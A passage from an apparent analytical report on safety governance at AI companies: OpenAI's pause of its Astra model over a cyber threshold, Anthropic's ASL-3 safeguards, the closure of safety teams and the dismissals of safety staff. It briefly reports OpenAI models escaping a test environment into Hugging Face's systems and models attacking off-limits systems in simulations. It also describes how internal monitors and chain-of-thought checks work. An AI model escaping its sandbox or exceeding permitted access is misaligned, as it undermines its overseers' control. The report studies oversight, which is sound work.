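By early December 2026, OpenAI had kept the pledge only in part. The evaluators are inside the company and have real material to examine, but their access covers only agreed topics, and Apollo's assignment ends after four months. An employee's access is usually broader and has no end date. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of what the company had promised. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages such evaluations across the industry. He still welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the organisations involved are credible. OpenAI calls it a first phase, so later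 phases could close the gap.

Anthropic's own commitment is hard to compare. Amodei (2026), writing about his own company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says it has begun working with embedded evaluators and wants a law to require them. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy predates this commitment and provides for outside reviewers of documents, but doesn't place anyone inside the company.

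Apollo's publication terms are better than METR's were in June. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo may use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. A tester inside OpenAI who thinks managers ignored a threshold can tell Apollo, but the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

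## When a safety threshold stopped work at an AI company

In August 2026, a threshold in OpenAI's framework led the company to pause some of its work on a model, even though the framework gives the company's Safety Advisory Group only the right to advise. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

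A model counts as Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. It also counts if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a general goal.

### From the finding to the release

In July, other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

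| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in research systems, then let some of this work resume; paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
| 6–7 August | Concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level; paused Astra work that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Reported the two-week pause; kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold |
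| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) described the training pause as about to begin, but by 18 August OpenAI said a pause had already happened.

OpenAI has not named the person who raised the finding. It credited several days of internal tests and "expert assessments", and said it had reached its conclusion the night before the announcement. The framework has a fast track for risks that develop suddenly, in which the advisory group's chair arranges an immediate response with the company's leaders. The speed of events fits that procedure, but OpenAI did not say whether it used it. The advisory group is named only at the end of the process, when OpenAI's *GPT-6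 Astra System Card* (2026) credits it with a recommendation on the safeguards and the company's leaders with deciding that the safeguards were good enough for launch. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*). He evidently supported the slowdown, but did not say in his post who had argued for it.

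The framework tells OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model, but the company did not stop all work on Astra. It stopped the activities that fell short of its new security rules and continued the training and tests that met them. The company could defend this by pointing out that on 7 August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level. For a model that merely "appears likely" to cross a threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to start work on safeguards. The required halt also ends once the company has specified the safeguards, although a separate rule requires them to reduce the risk enough during development. By the time OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, it had written the new rules and applied many of them, so the requirement to halt development may never have taken effect.

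OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it had not done so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still under way. The company therefore decided what a Critical model needed while it had one waiting for release.

### The safeguards that ended the pause

On 18 August many Astra and other cyber-related workloads were still paused, waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first. The new systems isolated code written by models, cut risky work off from the internet and encrypted saved copies of Astra. A new model also had to pass an alignment test before OpenAI's staff could use it.

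OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had previously left out some training and testing with tools. Automated detectors now check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The equivalent at the factory with the 90-degree rule would be a press that stops unless somebody proves that the gauge is wrong, so the operator would no longer have to persuade the shift manager to stop it.

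In OpenAI's own tests before the release, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of the hardest hacking tasks, Sol without its usual safeguards targeted off-limits systems in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI later cautioned that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable everywhere. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), selected organisations got the model first, with paying users to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

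OpenAI seems to have applied the threshold strictly. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, up from 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The challenges varied widely in difficulty, and neither model solved any of the seven that Irregular rated "Elite". A company trying to avoid its own threshold could have cited those results to argue for the lower "High" level. OpenAI relied instead on its own experts' tests, in which Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

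### Why OpenAI paused

The two-week training pause and the limits on running code followed the July incident, so that incident explains them better than the threshold does. In the week of the announcement, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios. Three other measures can be tied more closely to the finding on Astra: the pause in non-compliant work on that model, the monitoring of every use of it with tools, and the limits on who could use its cyber abilities.

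The hold on the largest training run is harder to classify. OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended, and said it needed an approach beyond its current framework. Altman said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI denied that its new measures were simply a reaction to the July incident, but the incident could still have made leaders more willing to listen when testers reported the result on Astra.

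Government pressure probably played some part, since a company that expects regulation has a reason to show that it can restrain itself. There is no sign of an order, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay. But that same week, officials were briefing companies on a planned process for reviewing models before release. An article posted by Rep. Lieu's office discussed OpenAI's announcement alongside a proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

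Staff may also have had influence without citing the framework. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of the company's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. If Freedman is right, the researchers had leverage because they were hard to replace, as Mechanic would have predicted, and the threshold gave the company a respectable reason to act.

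The pause may also have done OpenAI little commercial harm. The release came only 27 days after the announcement, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) quotes Altman as writing that he hoped the delay would be "not too long". Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI sees sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, and publicity about a model that is dangerously good at hacking may attract customers for those products. John Strand, who owns a security company, was unimpressed by the pause. He told Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, that AI companies had been warning others about the need for safeguards for over a year without adopting them.

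OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. The monitoring will probably cost more than the pause. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covers, so a fixed amount of computing power does about 17 per cent less of that work (1 − 1/1.2). Over a year, this is equivalent to losing about 61 days, more than four times the length of the two-week pause. OpenAI can buy more computing power to make up the difference, but a company that wanted only good publicity could have chosen something cheaper.

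OpenAI later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Withholding a model seems a bigger sacrifice than a four-week delay, although OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic had acted on a similar doubt more than a year earlier. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the protections that its Responsible Scaling Policy called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do so, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models, so it activated the protections as a precaution. It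 tightened security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and added filters to block help with such weapons.

Both companies treated "cannot rule out" as enough to act on, so the people who wanted fewer safeguards had to show that the model was safe without them. Testers did not have to prove that the model was doing harm, as the intern in Ali and colleagues' study had tried and failed to do for a product.

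The threshold changed the terms of Claude Opus 4's release but did not visibly delay it. A shock or government pressure explains this case less well, because no public incident like the one in July 2026 had come first and no American law required the protections. The low burden of the safeguards explains more of it, because Anthropic had prepared them in advance and its filters covered a narrow range of topics. But Anthropic may have prepared them because of the policy. OpenAI did something similar in June 2025, when it set out new safeguards as its models approached its High level for biology.

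Anthropic also loosened the ASL-3 security standard shortly before applying it. About a week before the release, it dropped the requirement to stop theft of the model weights by some employees with access to the systems that handle them. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, criticised the company for lowering the standard at the last minute. Staff who enforce a threshold can therefore persuade a company to apply it and still see some of its requirements removed.

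### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

In August 2026, four days before OpenAI reported its training pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report saying that the company would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there.

METR later found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November, used internal Anthropic data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the increase. Progress on vaguer tasks may be slower. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence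 METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It cited only its expectations of future models and "our overall rate of progress", and did not adopt METR's reasoning.

The timing suggests that METR's review influenced Anthropic, but the company could have reached its conclusion earlier and waited for the filing. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares publicly. Because American securities law makes companies liable for misleading statements to investors, lawyers would have had a strong reason to insist on disclosure whatever the safety staff thought. Employees could also have objected to the August report, but there is no public record of whether any did.

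Meeting this threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop work. The finding led to disclosure, and it may lead to an outside review.

### Google DeepMind

The nearest equivalent at Google DeepMind came in 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro passed a warning level set below the company's critical capability level for cyberattacks. In response, the company tested its models more often and sped up its work on safeguards, but it did not withhold the model. On AI research, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). An early warning gives staff something to cite while there is still time to prepare, which may prevent a pause later. It also makes the threshold's effect harder to see from outside, because extra testing attracts less notice than a delayed release.

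### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Dated internal records would help most in establishing whether staff enforced the threshold. If a tester at OpenAI cited the Critical threshold before any leader proposed a delay, and the leaders then changed their plans, staff enforcement would be the best explanation. If leaders had already chosen to delay after the July incident or a call from officials, the threshold would look more like a justification. Some of these records should exist, because the advisory group has to document its decision and reasoning. Former members of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which the company has reportedly closed, may also know who raised the finding.

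OpenAI's planned release date for Astra would show how much the pause cost. The company lost a month of sales if the model was due in early August, but almost nothing if it was due in early September. It would also help to know whether the computing power freed by the pause stood idle or went to other projects.

Reaching a threshold would test the rule better if the company had not been publicly embarrassed weeks earlier. ASL-3 comes closest to such a test, but it required safeguards that Anthropic had largely built. A harder test would be a model crossing a threshold with no recent scandal, no safeguards ready and a competitor about to launch.

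To judge how often thresholds work, researchers would also need the cases in which staff invoked a threshold and leaders overruled them. Companies have much more reason to announce a pause than to disclose that leaders rejected one, so public cases make thresholds seem to work more often than they do.

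## AI ethics and safety teams that were closed or absorbed

The employees who test models and argue over thresholds usually belong to a team, which a company can close or put under a new manager without changing its published policy. Since 2022, four technology companies have done this to at least seven ethics and safety teams, and the Financial Times reported an eighth case that the company disputes. Managers usually say the work will continue elsewhere. To check this, it helps to ask who assesses the risks afterwards, who can stop a release, and whether anyone still sees the risks across the whole company.

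### Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

Twitter's machine-learning ethics team had fewer than 20 people and studied whether the company's algorithms treated users unfairly. In 2021 its researchers found that Twitter's photo-cropping tool slightly favoured white people over Black people and women over men, and Twitter stopped cropping most photos automatically. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and about a week later laid off roughly half its staff, including all but one of the ethics team. Musk said Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. The company did not announce a replacement for the team.

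Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 members at its peak in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. They helped product teams apply the company's AI principles to particular designs. A reorganisation in October 2022 reduced the team to about seven people, and Microsoft laid them off in March 2023 while it was rushing to add OpenAI's models to its products. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules and reviews sensitive uses, and said it had added responsible-AI staff in product teams. Former members of the closed team said product staff often could not tell how the office's principles applied to their work, and that the team's job had been to show them.

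Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure, and Meta said they would keep supporting responsible development across the company. Layoffs had already shrunk the team. It had also needed long negotiations with other groups before it could start a project, so the move may have put some members closer to decisions. But their new managers had products to launch, and Meta named no central team to replace the old one.

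### Superalignment and AGI Readiness

OpenAI accounts for the other five cases. In 2023 it gave up looking for a new head of trust and safety and replaced that division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems would work on releasing models safely, Superalignment on controlling future AI smarter than humans, and Preparedness on assessing the risks of new models.

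OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company then had. Alignment researchers need computing power to run experiments on large models, so the promise set the team's computing budget as well as signalling the company's priorities. Fortune (2024), citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that it never received what OpenAI had promised. Because the promise was based on OpenAI's computing power in 2023, the team's share could also shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled in a year, 20 per cent of the 2023 amount would have been under 7 per cent of the new total.

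Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded its Superalignment team and spread the work among other research groups. Leike said that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). John Schulman, another co-founder, took charge of alignment research but left for Anthropic in August.

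That month Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that the number of staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Fortune (2024) published his estimate with a reply from OpenAI, which said it was proud of its record and its scientific approach to risk. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, and the total depends on who counts as safety staff. If he was roughly right, the departures did more damage than the reorganisation, because 30 researchers spread over several teams could still do most of their old work, but 16 could not.

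The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Part of its work went to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Brundage did not say where the remaining staff would go, according to Fortune (2024). One reason he gave for leaving was restrictions on publishing, according to Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry. He also wrote that no leading AI company, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI. Assessing whether that is true is no longer the job of someone who moves to an economics or policy team.

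### Mission Alignment and the merger of July 2026

OpenAI set up its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam, a long-serving safety researcher, and disbanded it early in 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that all seven employees moved to other teams and that Achiam became the company's "chief futurist". Platformer describes the team's job as promoting OpenAI's stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, instead quotes the company's own description, which was about keeping AI systems safe, trustworthy and in line with human values.

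Closing the team probably removed little oversight. Its seven members had no known part in release decisions, so they seem more likely to have mainly explained the mission to colleagues than to have checked how models behaved. But Achiam told colleagues in July that he was leaving, so the post that remained from the team lasted about five months. In August the company also lost Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics and reportedly its only dedicated ethicist, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. If so, her resignation left the company without a dedicated ethicist, at least for a while.

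The bigger change came in July 2026, when OpenAI put safety and research under one manager. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, told staff after the reorganisation that he was leaving. Zeff, who broke the story for Wired, had seen a memo about the reorganisation from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain would be interim head of Safety Systems and report to Glaese. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement, he said that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

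Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts the move as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. The newsletter writer aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, objects that Glaese reports to Chen, so every safety team now answers to the head of research. Chen's own reasons strengthen this objection, because when models come out more often, a safety reviewer has less time to make her case and is more likely to need support from someone whose job does not depend on the release schedule.

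The merger also makes it harder for OpenAI to follow the rule in the EU's code of practice that the executive who monitors severe risks must not also run research. Glaese's title covers both research and safety, so OpenAI would have to give the monitoring role to somebody else.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, within weeks of several of its models escaping from a test environment. The team assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to Calcalist's summary of the report, *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, the company divided the team's work among existing groups, with different teams responsible for areas such as cybersecurity and biological risks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president,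 defended the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". One source described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff that the company was not focused enough.

OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told reporters, adding that the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain, "our head of safety". Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) carries this statement as a correction to its original story. The site apologised to readers and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness.

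The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, admits that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, but notes that the two sides agree on most of the facts, including that senior staff in different subjects now hold the responsibility. She found no sign that anyone had lost a job, although Engadget's original story referred to staff cuts.

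OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether this arrangement is a team. OpenAI is right if a team is the people who do the work, but the Financial Times has a good case if a team needs a head, shared staff and a common view of the results. The company has confirmed the subject leads but has not said whether they share a budget or meet as a group. Jain could supply the common view, but she also runs the rest of Safety Systems.

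The team's history makes the dispute harder to settle. Obsolete reported in April 2025 that OpenAI already described its preparedness work as spread across several teams, with all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group. The team had changed leaders repeatedly. Aleksander Mądry moved to research on AI reasoning in July 2024, and his replacement, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down the following spring to work on healthcare. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head at $555,000 a year plus equity, according to Fortune (2025), and in February it hired Scandinaro from Anthropic. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported that Altman planned to work with him on changes across the company. Scandinaro held the post for about six months.

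OpenAI seems to have moved from a dispersed arrangement to a single leader and back again. The headline "disbanded" overstates what happened in July 2026 if the same people still run the same tests. But Engadget's correction may understate it, because OpenAI lost the head, the one person whose whole job was catastrophic risk.

The finding on Astra in early August and the Safety Advisory Group's review before that model's release suggest that the testing continued. But Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the group in 2025, left OpenAI in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Her one-year term may already have ended by then.

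In August Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had underestimated its models' real-world ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* connects this admission to the closure, which it treats as established, and asks who makes the estimates now and whether that person can stop a launch. The first question is fair, because OpenAI has named Jain but has not said who approves each assessment. On the second, the published framework leaves the power to stop a launch with the chief executive and the board. The underestimate came before the reported closure, when Preparedness still had a head, so splitting up the team can't have caused it.

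### Who assesses, who can stop a release and who sees the whole

| Team | Who assessed the risks afterwards | Who could stop a release | Who saw the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter machine-learning ethics, 2022 | Nobody named | Twitter's owner | Nobody named |
| Microsoft Ethics and Society, 2023 | Product teams | Executives, after central review of sensitive uses | Office of Responsible AI |
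| Meta Responsible AI, 2023 | Former members in product groups | Executives | No central team named |
| OpenAI Superalignment, 2024 | Other research teams | Chief executive; board could reverse | Head of alignment, who left in August 2024 |
| OpenAI AGI Readiness, 2024 | Chief economist, for part of the work | No change | Nobody named |
| OpenAI Mission Alignment, 2026 | Members' new teams, if anyone | No change | Chief futurist, who left in summer 2026 |
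| OpenAI Safety Systems, merged July 2026 | The same teams, under Jain | No change | Glaese |
| OpenAI Preparedness, disputed | Subject leads, under Jain | No change | Jain and the Safety Advisory Group |

None of these teams is known to have had the authority to stop a release, and the same executives held that authority before and after the closures. The companies lost, to varying degrees, staff with the time to look for problems and a shared view of what they had found. Twitter lost both at once. Microsoft kept a central office but lost staff who had worked closely with designers. OpenAI seems to have kept most of its testers in July 2026 while weakening the separate leadership above them.

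The third column of answers also explains how a company and a former employee can both be truthful when the company says the work continues and the former employee says it has stopped. Each task may have a new owner while nobody is responsible for combining the results.

### Safety staff inside product and research teams

Chen's main argument for embedding safety staff in other teams is that a researcher who sits beside the people training a model may see a strange result the day it appears and can change the training before it finishes. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed usually became involved too late to make such changes. Eastern's health physicists also owed much of their influence to being in the laboratories so often.

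Embedding may also stop other employees from treating safety as someone else's problem, the effect Pernell and colleagues suspected among bank managers. Brockman made a similar case in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, saying that stronger models put alignment and safety "even more front and center in terms of everyone's work". He also said that the right team for one phase of a company may be wrong for the next, and that OpenAI had worked off "a lot of management debt".

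Kalev and colleagues' results for diversity programmes suggest that making safety everyone's work can fail if nobody in particular is responsible for it. A company that embeds its safety staff in other teams therefore needs someone whose job is to notice when those staff are busy with other work.

### A separate team

A central team can combine findings that look acceptable one at a time. Suppose a company will not release a model with more than a 5 per cent chance of causing serious harm. The leads for biology, cyberattacks and self-improvement each put the risk in their own area at 3 per cent and approve the release. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to harm is about 8.7 per cent (1 − 0.97³), well above the limit, but only someone who sees all three estimates will notice.

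OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one internal team saw early signs of the models' misbehaviour in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant those signs were. Spreading safety staff across more teams could make such gaps more common, but this one occurred while Preparedness had its own head and Safety Systems was still separate from research. Having a central team therefore did not ensure that the warning reached the leaders. In 2025, a former employee had told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

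OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. These rules would help whether safety staff work in one team or are spread across several, but they probably matter more for dispersed staff, who cannot rely on a shared manager to pass a warning along.

A separate safety team can also refuse more easily than embedded staff can. An embedded researcher may depend for her pay and promotion on the manager whose launch she wants to delay, much as Edelman's affirmative action officers depended on the employers they had to check. She may also be the only person on her team who shares her view. Advent's surgical reformers needed to meet without defenders present, and a separate safety team already has such meetings. A company that embeds its staff would have to set them up, for example as a weekly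 meeting like the one Eastern's departmental coordinators used to compare problems.

Separation has its own drawbacks. Engineers may tell a central team less, and it may review models too late or write rules that nobody knows how to apply, as Microsoft's former staff said of its central office. A central team is also easier to close when a manager wants to cut costs, because that takes only one decision. Managers can reassign embedded staff one at a time, and outsiders are unlikely to hear of it.

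The best design probably includes both arrangements. Embedded staff find and fix problems, while a small central group with its own analysts, reporting to someone outside research, judges whether the fixes are enough. OpenAI's subject leads and its Safety Advisory Group could work this way, but that group's members are company leaders with other duties, and they depend on assessments from staff who report through research. If a company could have only one arrangement, embedding would be better for faults it can correct after release, such as a speech-recognition error, and a separate team would be better for risks of harm it cannot undo.

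### Closures make news and lasting teams do not

Reporters learn about closures from memos, leaks and people who resign. OpenAI dominates the list partly because it announces its safety teams with names, leaders and promises, so closing them makes headlines, while companies that never announce their teams can close them unnoticed. Brockman told CNBC that departures from OpenAI attract more attention than those from other organisations. This is probably true, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

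Safety teams' successes leave less public evidence than their closures. When an embedded researcher persuades a manager to retrain a model, or a central team finds a fault that engineers fix the same week, neither the company nor the staff have much reason to publicise it. Twitter's photo-cropping tool is an exception, because the team published its analysis. Researchers would need to know how often safety findings changed a model or a release date before and after a closure to tell whether it made the company less careful. The companies do not publish such figures, so a list of closures can show that safety teams are insecure but not how much influence they had.

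Some teams have grown. Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team reported that it grew by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent in the first eight months of 2024, nearly doubling in total. Microsoft said that the number of its employees working on responsible AI rose from 350 to more than 400 in the second half of 2023, the year it closed Ethics and Society. Just over half of them worked on it full time. These figures are self-reported and do not measure whether anyone took the staff's advice.

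At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group gained authority while other teams lost theirs. When the company consolidated its safety governance in 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete that Agarwal was in charge of all decisions about which safeguards a model needed. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, in the same weeks that the Preparedness team lost its leader. The company did not say how many people moved or how long they would stay.

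## Dismissals and resignations of individual AI safety staff

A company can keep its safety team and still dismiss the member who objects most, or make her want to leave. The employee then usually says the company punished her for raising a problem, and the company says she broke an unrelated rule. Outsiders can rarely tell who is right because the employer holds most of the records, but they can separate what both sides accept from what only one side claims.

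### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led a Google research team on the ethics of AI. In 2020 they and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. It covered the models' energy use, the prejudices they absorb from internet text, and the difficulty of checking so much training data. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked, among other conditions, to be told who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, and offered to agree a leaving date if Google refused. She also emailed an internal list for women in Google's AI research group, saying their work on diversity was changing nothing.

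In December 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, because parts of an email she had sent fell short of what it expected from a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, told staff that she and her co-authors had submitted their paper for review one day before its deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and had ignored recent work on reducing language models' energy use and bias. Members of her team replied that reviewers often approved papers at shorter notice. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. The two sides broadly agree on the order of events but disagree about whether Gebru resigned and whether the review rules were the real reason Google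 blocked the paper.

Mitchell then searched her work messages, reportedly with an automated script, for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and fired her in February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had tried to use her position to raise concerns about inequality and about Gebru's dismissal. Both accounts could be true, because an employee who gathers evidence against her employer often copies material the employer considers confidential.

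Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that Gebru's departure had made some staff question their place at the company. Google held an internal inquiry but did not publish its findings. It put Marian Croak in charge of its responsible-AI work the day before it fired Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with Gebru. Samy Bengio, the manager who had supported both women, resigned in April, and two members of the team later joined a research institute that Gebru had founded. In May, Croak said Google planned to double its AI ethics staff to 200.

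### Outside readers at OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024. It fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked on safety for a time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing the sensitive details. He had also given some directors a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

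Office politics is another possible explanation. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune that the removal of three safety-minded directors after that attempt had "sealed the deal" for him. He thought colleagues focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence were "increasingly marginalized", though he admitted he could not see what was happening behind the scenes.

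### The departures of February 2026

Several AI company staff publicly announced their departures within a few days in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted his resignation letter. According to Tech Brew (2026), he worried about "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI and wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most. The letter expressed general unease, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether Anthropic had broken any rule.

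Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned from OpenAI that week over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She compared the company's path to Facebook's and argued in The New York Times that users had confided in the chatbot to an unprecedented degree. She thought they could be manipulated. OpenAI also fired a senior safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by the American radio station KFGO. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague because of his sex, an allegation she called "absolutely false". No connection between her opposition and her dismissal has been established.

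Neither woman had much of a written rule to cite. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and the company had dropped persuasion from it in 2025. Hitzig's and the executive's position was therefore more like that of the AI ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed than that of a tester who can cite a threshold. Hitzig reached more people by resigning in a newspaper than she could have inside the company, but she lost her say in how OpenAI designed the advertisements.

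### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 news broke that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) reports that this came two days after Greg Brockman, the company's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of the accord's four commitments was to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

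Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Korbak had worked at Anthropic. In 2025 the three had started a paper, with authors from across the industry, on reading a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering. Overseers can search that reasoning for signs that a model is planning something forbidden. The method stops working if companies build models that reason in a form nobody can read.

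The three gave their accounts in social media posts and in a letter of 8 October to OpenAI's oversight bodies.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Reason the person was given | The person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he got no details and nothing in writing |
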